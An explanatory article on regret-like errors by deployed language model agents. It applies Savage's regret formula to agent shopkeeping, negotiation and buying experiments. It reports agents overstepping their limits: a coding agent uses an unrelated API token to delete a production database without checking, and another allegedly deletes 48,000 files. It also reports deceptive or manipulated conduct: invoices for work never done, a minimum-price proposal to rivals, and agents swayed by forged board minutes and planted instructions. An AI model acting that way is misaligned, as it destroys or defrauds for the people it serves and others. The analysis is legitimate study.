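# Regret-like errors in the decisions of deployed language model agents, and how to classify them

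## What is a regret-like error, and what is the choice compared with?

A language model agent makes a regret-like error when it chooses an option that is worse for the people it serves than another option it could have taken. For example, an agent makes a small regret-like error if it pays $105 for a part that the same seller offers for $100. The size of the error is the difference between the result of the chosen option and the result the best available alternative would have produced. Statisticians have had a formula for this difference since the early 1950s, and most now call it regret. "Regret-like error" is not an established term. Decision theorists, people who build tests for agents and engineers who examine failed runs all study parts of the subject, mostly under other names.

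### Agents, steps and alternatives

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program around it turns some of that text into actions. The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model writes a request, for instance to open a web page or send a payment. The surrounding program, known as the harness, carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which uses it to write the next request. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, contrasts agents, which write and run code, manage files and work across several applications, with the chatbots of a couple of years earlier, which only answered questions. It defines an agent as a model that "directs its own processes and tool use". This part of the definition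 matters for the study of errors because, if a fixed script pays an invoice whatever the model writes, the person who wrote the script made the choice.

Each turn of the loop is a step, and a run's trajectory is the full record of what the agent saw, wrote and did. In a purchasing run, the agent might search for suppliers, read a price page, read a forecast, ask about the deadline and then place the order. At each step, it could have done something else for its principal, the person or organisation it acts for.

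What else the agent could have done depends on its tools, permissions, budget, remaining time and instructions. An agent with no telephone line could not have called the supplier, and one with a $90 limit could not have bought at $100. An alternative is feasible if it falls within all these limits, and the agent's choice is compared only with feasible alternatives. Some of these, such as waiting, asking the principal, looking something up or making a copy before deleting, are easy to overlook because they leave so little trace. The feasible alternatives also change during a run, since an offer that was open at step three may have closed by step five.

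Planning problems allow an exact version of this comparison. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) set agents 43 tasks in areas such as routing, scheduling and staffing, and used optimisation software to work out which plans were feasible on the day and which of those was best. In one task, the records say a vehicle is due back at the depot by 11:40, but today it must be back by 10:00. A route that returns it at 11:00 may well be shorter, but it isn't feasible, so it can't be the plan the agent should have chosen. A feasible plan gets a loss equal to the fraction by which it falls short of the best one, capped at 1, and an infeasible plan gets a loss of 1. The agent can learn of the 10:00 deadline only by asking the person who knows it. Asking is also a feasible action, so the value of information, the expected gain from learning a fact before choosing, is part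 of the same subject.

### The formula

The formula comes from the American statistician Leonard Savage. According to the historian of economics Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, Savage published it in 1951 in a long review of a book by Abraham Wald, who had recast statistics as a theory of how to act under uncertainty. Savage's homely example in that review was a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Write V(a, s) for the value to the principal if the agent takes action a and the world turns out to be in state s. Then

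**regret(a, s) = max over a′ of V(a′, s) − V(a, s)**

where a′ runs over all the feasible alternatives, including a itself. Regret is therefore never negative, and it is zero for the best option. With costs in place of values the subtraction turns round: the cost of the option chosen minus the cost of the cheapest feasible one. Gains passed up count as much as money spent, so a shop-running agent that turns away a $100 order for soft drinks can have a regret without paying out a cent. Added up over a series of choices the same quantity becomes cumulative regret, the usual yardstick for whether an agent learns.

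Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics* (first published in 1954), calls this quantity "loss". Some had proposed "regret", but that term seemed to Savage "charged with emotion" and liable to suggest that the person always finds out about the loss. Both concerns also apply to agents. The quantity does not indicate whether a model has feelings, and it exists whether or not anyone discovers the better option.

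The formula also compares each choice with the best alternative, where Wald had used a baseline of zero. Wald's rule was to minimize the largest possible loss. Savage objected with the example of a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it means a loss of 1 unit either way. Using it means a loss of 10 if it is defective and a gain of 1 if it is sound. Someone who follows Wald's rule will replace the ladder however many tests show it to be sound, because replacing it guarantees a loss of no more than 1. Under Savage's comparison, replacing a sound ladder has a regret of 2 and using a defective one has a regret of 9, so a good test is worth having.

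### A part that costs $100

Suppose an agent has to buy a part by the end of the month, and its principal cares only about the price. It can buy now for $100 or wait. The agent knows that if it waits, the price will fall to $80 with probability 0.8 and rise to $150 with probability 0.2.

| | Price falls (probability 0.8) | Price rises (probability 0.2) | Average cost | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
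| Buy now | pays $100, regret $20 | pays $100, regret $0 | $100 | $20 |
| Wait | pays $80, regret $0 | pays $150, regret $50 | $94 | $50 |

Waiting costs 0.8 × $80 + 0.2 × $150 = $94 on average, which is the best the agent could do with what it knew. Buying now costs $6 more, so its ex ante regret is $6. Waiting has an ex ante regret of zero.

*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measures models in this way. It defines regret as the gap in expected loss between the action the model reports and the optimal action, with both losses calculated from the correct probabilities. The method asks for the model's probability separately from its action, which makes it possible to distinguish a bad forecast from a bad use of a good one. For example, an agent that puts the chance of a fall at 0.6 calculates an expected cost of $108 for waiting, and buys. Another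 agent correctly puts the chance at 0.8 but buys anyway. Both have an ex ante regret of $6, but they need different repairs.

Ex post regret takes the outcome as known. If the price rises, the agent that waited has an ex post regret of $50 and the agent that bought has none. If the price falls, the agent that bought has an ex post regret of $20 and the agent that waited has none.

Ex post regret, averaged over all possible outcomes, ranks the options the same way as ex ante regret. Here the average is 0.8 × $20 = $16 for buying and 0.2 × $50 = $10 for waiting, so the difference is again $6. Each average is $10 higher than the corresponding ex ante figure, and that $10 is the value of knowing next month's price today. But evaluators of deployed agents usually see only one outcome, and ex post regret for a single outcome can rank the options differently.

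Minimax regret is a third standard, and the one Savage's 1951 review discussed as a general rule for decisions without probabilities. It picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Buying can go wrong by $20 and waiting by $50, so under minimax regret the agent buys. (Savage also allowed choices by lot. An agent that buys with probability 5/7 and otherwise waits has an expected regret of about $14.29 whichever way the price moves.)

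So the two standards give different answers for the same purchase, though both calculations are correct. Ex ante regret favours waiting, which suits a principal that buys hundreds of parts a year and can expect results close to the average. Minimax regret favours buying, which might suit a principal that doesn't trust the forecast. For a small workshop with $120 in the bank, a $150 bill may do harm out of proportion to the extra dollars. If V measures that harm instead of dollars, even ex ante regret may favour buying. An evaluator therefore has to establish what the principal values before calculating regret.

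Evaluators should be wary of relying on minimax regret, because adding an option that nobody takes can reverse the choice between the others. Savage credits this objection to the statistician Herman Chernoff. Suppose the example also includes a speculative supplier whose price will be $40 if the market falls and $400 if it rises. This supplier costs $112 on average, the worst of the three options. But a buyer at $100 could now have paid $40, so buying has a worst regret of $60, against $50 for waiting and $300 for the speculative supplier. The minimax regret choice therefore switches from buying to waiting because of an offer that the rule also excludes, while the ex ante comparison between buying and waiting is unchanged. Savage compared this to a customer who, on hearing that the butcher has geese, asks for duck instead of chicken, and he regarded minimax regret as a rule of thumb at best.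 The 1972 preface goes further and lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

Ex ante regret is the better default for judging whether an agent decided well, because it takes into account only what the agent knew when it made the choice. Ex post regret is the right measure of how much money was lost.

### Sound choices that end badly

If a hundred agents with independent forecasts like this one all wait, about twenty of them will pay $150. Users will complain about those twenty runs, although the agent chose correctly in each. An agent that bought just before the price rose made the worse choice, even if it looks shrewd in hindsight.

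People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students short accounts of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart bypass with an 8% death rate. The decision got an average rating of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all the matched pairs, the average rating was 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. In the wider set of experiments, participants who were asked agreed that outcomes should not affect their ratings, but outcomes affected them anyway. A pre-registered replication with 692 online participants, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), also found that outcomes affected how people rated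 decisions.

Baron and Hershey accept one use of outcomes in judging decisions. When a judge does not know what the decision maker knew, a bad outcome is some evidence that the decision maker had reason to expect it. This justification is weaker for agents, because the trajectory shows what information the model had been given when it chose. An evaluator with the trajectory can look up the forecast the agent read, for example, and has little need to infer it from the outcome.

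Agents often apologise after a bad result, but an apology may not mean that the choice was an error. The same model writes it after seeing the outcome, and there is evidence that chance outcomes can influence such text. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) used 256 artificial tasks, each with two interchangeable tools and a log of past runs. The better tool had succeeded in 80 to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50 to 70%. In the relevant condition, a scripted agent had used the better tool and hit a random failure. A model then wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model, given the full log and the lesson, named the tool it would call next.

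On average, the 11 models named the worse tool in 11.6% of sessions that held the lesson and 0.4% of sessions with an irrelevant note in its place. Qwen 3.8 Max named the worse tool in 39.1% of cases, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Some of the switching is defensible because, in half the logs, a recent failure might have signalled a fault that was still there. The effect was about 18 percentage points with those logs, and only about 4 with the other half, which included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. When Nakayashiki added an instruction to judge the decision by what was known before the outcome, the overall rate fell to 7.5%.

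These were written lessons in a laboratory set-up, and nobody has shown that apologies to customers behave the same way. But the result is enough to show that self-criticism is not proof of error. Right after the better tool fails, a model can write a note that leads its successor away from that tool, even though the log contains evidence in the tool's favour.

### Choices that are wrong on anyone's values

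Whether the agent should have waited depends on the probabilities and on how the principal feels about a $150 bill. Dominated choices can be judged without knowing either. An option is dominated when a feasible alternative is better in some respect and worse in none. For example, paying $105 for a part is dominated if the same seller offers the same part on the same terms for $100.

Savage defines dominance over states of the world. Option f dominates option g if f is certain to do at least as well as g, and the dominance is strict if g does not also dominate f. Savage calls an option admissible if no other option strictly dominates it. Two people with quite different forecasts will agree about which options are dominated if they agree about which events are impossible. Dominated choices are therefore the safest errors for an evaluator to count, because identifying them requires only the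 list of options, not a forecast or a weighing of risks.

In the $100 example neither option dominates the other, since buying is cheaper if the price rises and waiting is cheaper if it falls. Buying now still has an ex ante regret of $6, so an agent can avoid every dominated choice and still lose money on average. A dominated choice can also have zero ex post regret. Suppose the agent waits, but through a broker that adds a $5 fee only when the price goes up. Plain waiting dominates this choice, because it costs $80 or $150 instead of $80 or $155. Yet if the price falls, as it does four times in five, the agent pays $80 and its ex post regret is zero, so someone auditing the purchase by its result would find nothing wrong.

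The dominance test is reliable only if the options are compared on everything the principal cares about. For example, a $100 part does not dominate a $105 part with a longer warranty. A principal may also care about delivery dates, or about avoiding a certain supplier, for reasons that appear nowhere in the agent's files.

### Losses that do not count

A bad result involves no regret if every feasible option would have led to it. If the same amount is added to the cost of every option in a given state of the world, it cancels in the formula's subtraction. A flat $15 delivery charge on any order raises all the prices in the example but leaves the regrets at $20 and $50. Savage's example is a coin-guessing game in which the player owes a tax of 10 if the odd coin out is a penny. The loss excludes this tax because the player's decisions cannot change which coin is the odd one, but it includes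 the fee of 1 for inspecting a coin and the penalty of 8 for a wrong guess.

Tang and colleagues describe an agent that plans a blend of ingredients for a sweet factory, using records in which some prices are out of date. At today's true prices, the best possible profit is $2,800. With the old glucose-syrup price it would have been $3,250, so the factory is $450 worse off than expected from its records. But the best blend is the same at either price, so the regret from not knowing the new one is zero. A change in the maltose price, however, does alter the best blend, and an agent that knows everything except that price can end up with a plan about 9% short of the best. A manager who looked only at the drop in profit would blame the agent in both cases.

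*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers, and the models' average test score collapsed. A harsher penalty can lower the score of even the best possible policy, so the drop alone would prove little. But regret against the best policy also rose on every dataset, which shows that most of the lost score was avoidable.

Costs that the principal has accepted also don't count as errors by the agent. Suppose a company lets its agent buy only from approved suppliers, and the agent pays an approved supplier $100 for a part that sells for $85 elsewhere. The extra $15 results from the company's rule, and the agent made no error by following it, whether or not the rule is sensible. Similarly, a principal that asks for a fixed price and no surprises has agreed to give up the $6 that waiting would save on average.

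Whether the $15 is regret then depends on what the company instructed. Anthropic points out that agents with less human oversight have more room to misread what users intend. If the company wrote "prefer approved suppliers" and the agent treated this as a ban on all others, it could have taken the $85 offer, so the $15 is regret.

### Why "regret-like"

The regret in the $100 example can be calculated exactly because the example gives the probabilities and both prices. For a deployed agent, we have only its trajectory and the price it paid. If it bought at $100, there may be a later price to compare with, but if it dropped one supplier and bargained with another, nobody knows what price the first would have accepted.

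A small error in the estimated chance of a price fall can also reverse the verdict. Waiting is cheaper on average only if that chance is above 5/7, or about 71%. If it is 0.8, the agent that bought made a $6 mistake. If it is 0.7, waiting would have cost an average of $101, $1 more than buying. An evaluator who counts the $6 against the agent is relying on a forecast accurate enough to distinguish 0.7 from 0.8, and few forecasts of a parts market are that accurate.

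Helzner (2026) faced this problem in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, which tests how language models sort insurance claims. There was no answer key. Making one would have meant asking experts what they would choose in every case, which is expensive, and the key would have depended on which experts were asked. Scores based on outcomes would have depended partly on luck. Helzner therefore dropped the external comparison and measured how closely a model's choices follow its own expected values, on a scale from random choice to perfect maximisation. This method needs no key, but it doesn't test whether the model's expectations are accurate. An agent that is sure prices will rise, and buys accordingly every time, is perfectly consistent but may be losing $6 on every part.

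When an evaluator can compute the best feasible alternative, as with the planning tasks or the two price tags in one shop, the error is regret in Savage's sense. The term here is "regret-like" because in most recorded cases someone has had to estimate that alternative, and the estimate is only as good as that person's account of what else the agent could have done, what information it had at the time and what its principal wanted.

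## What have agents lost when they buy, sell and bargain for people?

Trade is one of the easier places to look for regret-like errors, because the rejected alternative often has a price too. For about a month in the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models behave when they run things on their own, let an agent manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the result. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent was Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, and its instructions told it to make a profit. It could search the web, write to wholesalers, change prices and talk to customers over Slack, the office messaging service. The shop lost money, partly through choices like these:

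| What Claudius chose | What else it could have done | What the difference cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answered a $100 offer for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, by promising to keep the request in mind | Buy the six-pack online for $15 and sell it | Up to $85, before delivery and handling |
| Quoted prices for metal cubes without researching them | Look up the cost, then add a margin | No total given, but a large purchase of cubes caused the steepest fall in the shop's value |
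| Kept Coke Zero at $3.00 beside a staff fridge that held it for free | Stock something else | No figure, probably small |
| Gave staff a 25% discount, announced an end to discount codes, then offered them again within days | Keep to full prices | Up to a quarter of the price on each discounted sale |

Only the Irn-Bru offer has both a known purchase price and a known offer from a buyer, and even there the regret is at most $85. Andon Labs charged the shop by the hour for physical work, and some customers enjoyed teasing the agent, so the buyer might never have paid the $100. With the cubes, the error was in the price the agent quoted. Once the shop had bought them, selling them cheaply may have been the best option left. But turning down the orders would have cost nothing, so the regret was at least the total loss on the cubes sold below cost.

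The Coke Zero and the discounts were errors given what Claudius knew at the time. A customer had told it about the fridge of free drinks. An employee had asked why it gave a staff discount when "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees", and Claudius called this an excellent point.

The evidence for all four is Anthropic's own account of one model in one shop. The company picked the anecdotes and did not publish a full ledger. It also reported some things Claudius did well, such as quickly finding two suppliers of Dutch products when someone asked for a brand of chocolate milk. Nobody had a human manager run the same shop for a month, so we can't tell how much of the overall loss the agent wasted and how much any shopkeeper would have lost with those customers.

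### What better tools changed

Later in 2025 the two companies changed almost everything at once. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), they moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and gave it customer-tracking software, a browser for comparing suppliers, payment links so customers could pay before it ordered, and a stock list that always showed what it had paid for each item. After these changes, loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

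Anthropic gives much of the credit to new instructions that made Claudius check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a customer's request for a new product. Checking first was the alternative that Claudius had neglected with the cubes. Quoted prices rose and promised waits got longer, but both became more realistic.

A second agent, Seymour Cash, joined as chief executive, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A 25% discount on a $4 snack costs the shop $1, while a refund costs the full $4, so counting only discounts would overstate the improvement. Cash denied more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have started making money despite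 Cash.

It is unclear how much of the recovery came from better models, because the tools and instructions also changed, and Anthropic notes that its staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals.

Some bad decisions got through anyway. An engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed now. Cash drafted one for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, under which the shop would pay the difference if the price rose. Suppliers were already charging up to $0.80, and at that price the shop would have owed $60. The contract would also have broken a 1958 US law against onion futures. Claudius responded to reports of shoplifting by offering an employee $10 an hour to act as a guard, which was below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone. In both cases the agent could have checked first or declined. Neither mistake lost money, because an employee stepped in,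 so neither would appear in a ledger.

Anthropic then handed the shop to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* as a harder test. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) summarises the newspaper's account. Nearly 70 journalists took part, and they twice talked Claudius into cutting every price to zero, first by appealing to its "communist roots" and later with forged minutes of a board meeting. Claudius also approved orders for a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, all of which it gave away. It could have left its prices alone and refused the orders. By the end it was more than $1,000 in the red. Anthropic had invited the reporters to find weaknesses, so a shop with ordinary customers would presumably lose less.

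### Newer models, with play money and real money

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the business, *Vending-Bench 2*. Each model gets $500 and a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is the money in the bank at the end. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or change the terms after agreeing to them. On the September 2026 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra finished with $15,515 on average over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The record had been rising by about $822 a month. According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers.

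A model's balance doesn't measure its regret, because nobody has worked out the most a perfect shopkeeper could earn in this simulation. But all the models have the same tools and starting money, so Astra's result is a rough lower bound on what was possible. Opus 5 fell about $4,300 short of Astra's result.

A score in dollars can also reward conduct that a real owner would not want. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that in a competitive version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Undercutting them may have raised its balance, but a real shop that proposes minimum prices to its competitors risks an antitrust case.

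Results have been worse with real money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, had three current models think up and run five businesses each. All 15 lost money, with losses ranging from $18 to $503 for a service that printed funeral programmes. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000 and ran for 77 hours without human help. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but spent heavily on advertising and lost an average of $203 per business. Gemini 4 Neon lost an average of $256. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with the smallest average loss, $89, although it sold nothing.

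An agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have lost nothing. Each business therefore has an ex post regret of at least the amount it lost, and the true figure is higher because the losses exclude the cost of running the models. It is less clear whether the spending was a mistake at the time. Advertising for a new business can take longer than three days to pay off, and five businesses per model is a small sample.

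Astra's first place shows why results and decisions need separate judgements. It applied a 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, in one case even though the Santa actor was available in time. The $89 does not include those lost sales. Astra had calculated that doing nothing would pay best, and the results of the other ten businesses suggest that it was right. But according to the Chinese outlet 新智元, in *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data.

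Idle agents are difficult to judge for a similar reason. For Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, a computer, 72 hours and the instruction to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. Almost all of them spent most of the time asleep, and one slept for more than 40 hours at a stretch. This looks like a large missed gain, but the hours awake earned nothing either, and the agents used up about $2,800 in computing charges against $360 in actual purchases. Sleep may have been the cheapest thing they did. It was certainly better than what Qwen 3.8 did, which was to send strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it had never performed. (Bottleneck Labs voided them.)

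Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of walk-in businesses. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna, the agent that runs a shop named Andon Market, received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. It soon placed large unnecessary orders, and Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) identified candles as one of the products. Luna could have ordered a small first batch and waited to see how it sold, but there is no published figure for the surplus candles. By September, the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A Stockholm café run by another of the company's agents started much better, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). An owner can learn little about the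 agents' choices from these last two reports, because a human manager might also have failed in San Francisco or filled the café in Stockholm.

### The same bike at two prices

None of these businesses had an identical counterpart run by a different agent for comparison. Anthropic set up such a comparison in December 2025 and described it the following April in *Project Deal* (2026). It recruited 69 employees and gave each of them an agent with $100 to spend. Claude first interviewed each person, for less than ten minutes, about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in a Slack channel without consulting the people they represented again.

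Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everybody. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, instead. Participants met and handed over the goods for only one run, an all-Opus one in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

The parallel markets show how the same seller would have done with a different agent, which an ordinary sale can't show. Each seller entered every market with the same item, instructions and lowest acceptable price. In the mixed runs, each seller got a randomly chosen model. So if Haiku's sellers get less on average, it can't be because they owned worse things or cared less about money.

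An Opus agent sold one participant's broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. Haiku could have asked for more or held out longer, and its lower price cost the seller $27. The bike might have fetched even more than $65. The Opus agent had opened at $75, and the buyer's agent had already advertised that it would pay up to $100 for the right bike.

A single pair of sales is still weak evidence, because the markets differ from the first message on and the same model might get a different price on a second attempt. Averages are more reliable. Across 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. Anthropic also analysed all 782 deals from the four runs, adjusting for differences between items and for which model was on the other side. It estimated that an Opus agent got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling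 an item and paid $2.45 less when buying one, or about 13% and 12% of the mean price of $20.05. Chance alone would rarely produce differences this large (p = 0.030 and p = 0.015).

In the real market, the average participant sold 2.7 items and bought 2.7. Having Haiku as an agent would have cost someone trading at those rates roughly $14. That figure leaves out the value of the deals Haiku did not make, and Opus users completed about two more deals each. But Anthropic points out that the price estimates cover only completed deals, so they may be too high if Opus was better at picking promising deals.

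The buyer kept the $27 that the seller lost on the bike. Regret in bargaining applies to one principal at a time, and one side's error is often the other side's gain.

Asking for a tougher negotiator did not protect participants either. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking price, Anthropic found no significant effect. Buyers who gave the same instruction did not pay less.

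### Why participants did not notice

After the markets closed, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Satisfaction was 0.217 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, but a gap of that size could easily be chance. Anthropic also asked participants to rank the four bundles of purchases and sales that their agents had produced. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus bundle and 11 preferred the Haiku one.

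Lack of information explains part of this. Participants did not know which model had acted for them in which run. A broken folding bike has no list price, so $38 after friendly haggling looks as reasonable as $65. A loss of two or three dollars is also small compared with the uncertainty about what a second-hand item is worth.

But the participants had seen the results of all four runs before they ranked them. Some of the 11 might have compared the prices and still preferred the Haiku bundle because it contained something they wanted more. If so, they weren't overlooking a loss, since the dollar figures don't measure how much people liked what they got.

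The ratings are also weaker evidence that people didn't notice the difference than they first appear. With 28 people, the split would have had to reach 20 to 8 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so 17 to 11 is compatible with a real preference for Opus. If one end of the fairness scale meant unfair to the seller and the other unfair to the buyer, bad deals for Haiku's sellers and buyers would cancel out in the averages. The cautious reading is that Anthropic measured a loss in prices and could not detect it in what people said. In normal use, a principal would see one result instead of four and would have even less chance of noticing the difference.

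### Taking the first offer

A buyer's agent can also lose money by accepting an offer before better ones arrive. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market, mostly at Microsoft, to study this and other habits. Assistant agents shop for customers who want, say, a particular Mexican dish at a restaurant with parking, and other agents answer for the businesses. The value of a purchase to the customer is

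**U = V × F − P**

where P is the price, F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any, and V is what it is worth to the customer to have the need met, set at twice the average price of the items.

Suppose the items cost $20 on average, so V is $40. A restaurant that meets every requirement for $18 gives the customer $22 of value. One that meets them all for $21 gives $19, so choosing it has a regret of $3. A third charges $18 but has no parking, so an order there gives −$18, a regret of $40. Bansal and colleagues could calculate the best purchase for each customer exactly because they generated every menu and price, which nobody can do for the folding bike.

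The agents chose the first proposal they received in 60 to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first every time in some conditions. The lowest rate was for GPT-4.1 when hiring contractors, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

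A customer loses nothing when an agent accepts the first of several equally good offers, so the habit is not an error in itself. When Bansal and colleagues gave agents the three best-matching businesses to start with, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total value for customers. When the search returned 100 results instead of three, that total fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, by 44% for GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that a longer list brings in more poor early offers, which the agents then accept. They did not test this separately, so the loss from the first-offer habit alone is unknown. The businesses and customers were synthetic, and the models all date from 2025 or earlier.

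The same study added false awards, invented reviews and fake instructions to the businesses' descriptions. These had almost no effect on Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-4o often sent all its payments to the businesses that used them. The fixed descriptions were an easier test than the newsroom, where reporters could read Claudius's replies and try another story.

### Eggs and a second snowboard

Other agents have bought things that their principals did not want at any price. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reports that the investor Matt Smith received 72 eggs in November 2026 after giving a shopping agent a photo of a grocery list. The agent had put four cartons of 18 in the cart. Agents' explanations of their own errors are poor evidence of the cause. This agent first suggested that it had misread the line for eggs, but eggs were not on the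 list.

The agent could have left the eggs out or asked Smith about them. The loss was at most the price of four cartons, minus the value of any eggs Smith's household ate. The evidence is a screenshot of the conversation, posted by Smith. In it, the agent wrote that Smith had checked out the cart, so Smith apparently had a chance to catch the mistake and missed it too.

In Project Deal, an agent made a similar purchase when it bought its principal a snowboard identical to one the principal already owned. It is harder to blame the agent in this case, because the interview had been short and the rules did not allow it to ask questions once trading had begun. If the agent had no way to learn about the first snowboard, buying the second may have been sensible given what it knew, and the loss resulted from Anthropic's decision to rule out questions. Anthropic says it would not recommend deploying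 agents this way.

### Missed gains leave no trace

The eggs became a news story because they arrived at someone's door. The Irn-Bru order may have been worth more, but it does not appear in the shop's accounts. It is public only because people at Anthropic read the conversation and thought it worth mentioning. Likewise, the money from the customers Astra turned away could not appear as a loss because it never came in.

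Even a full trajectory may not be enough to find a missed gain. It will include any offer the agent refused, but if the agent accepts the first quote and stops, there is no second quote to record. The record of Haiku's bike sale shows a completed deal, a polite exchange and $38 of income. The missed $27 is known only because Anthropic ran another market.

Collections of incidents therefore over-represent unwanted deliveries, giveaways and anything funny enough to share. The setting adds to this bias. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven agent-run vending machines, all in the offices of AI companies and businesses close to them, where customers know they are dealing with a model and some will test it for fun. Missed gains are therefore almost certainly undercounted, but nobody can say by how much, because outside an experiment like Project Deal there is no second market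 to show what the better price would have been.

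## What have agents destroyed when they could have checked first?

Destroyed data is easier to notice than a missed sale. In most of the recorded cases, the agent could easily have asked, made a copy or read a page of documentation before deleting anything. Establishing what happened is harder, because the best-known accounts come from angry owners and from companies defending their products, and news reports often repeat the first version even after new facts emerge.

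### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that provides car rental firms with software for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one those firms depended on. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the company's founder, Crane, posted the next day.

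The agent was working in staging, PocketOS's test environment, when it came across a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the company's data. It found an API token, a kind of password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for deleting volumes. Railway's system carried out the agent's request without asking for confirmation, erasing the production data and the backups stored with it.

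Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. It could have reported the mismatch and waited, looked up what the volume contained, or read Railway's documentation, which warned that deleting a volume through the API was permanent. A Railway employee quoted that warning in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, to another customer who had lost a volume on 13 April. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation is weak evidence, but nothing in Crane's account suggests that the agent checked.

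Two conditions made the agent's guess more damaging. First, its token gave access to everything in the account. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that customers could easily miss them. Second, the agent deleted the volume through the API, where deletions took effect at once. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it.

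Crane wrote the post before the data was recovered. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the recovery took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive had contacted Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

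So PocketOS ended up with more than a day of disruption and a lot of emergency work, a much smaller loss than three months of records. The agent had no reason to expect the recovery, since Crane himself didn't know for over 30 hours whether one was possible. Its ex ante regret was therefore much larger than PocketOS's eventual loss.

### A test copy that led to the real files

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a working project in 103 seconds. The post has since been removed, and Antipov (2026) notes in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* also calls the deletion alleged.

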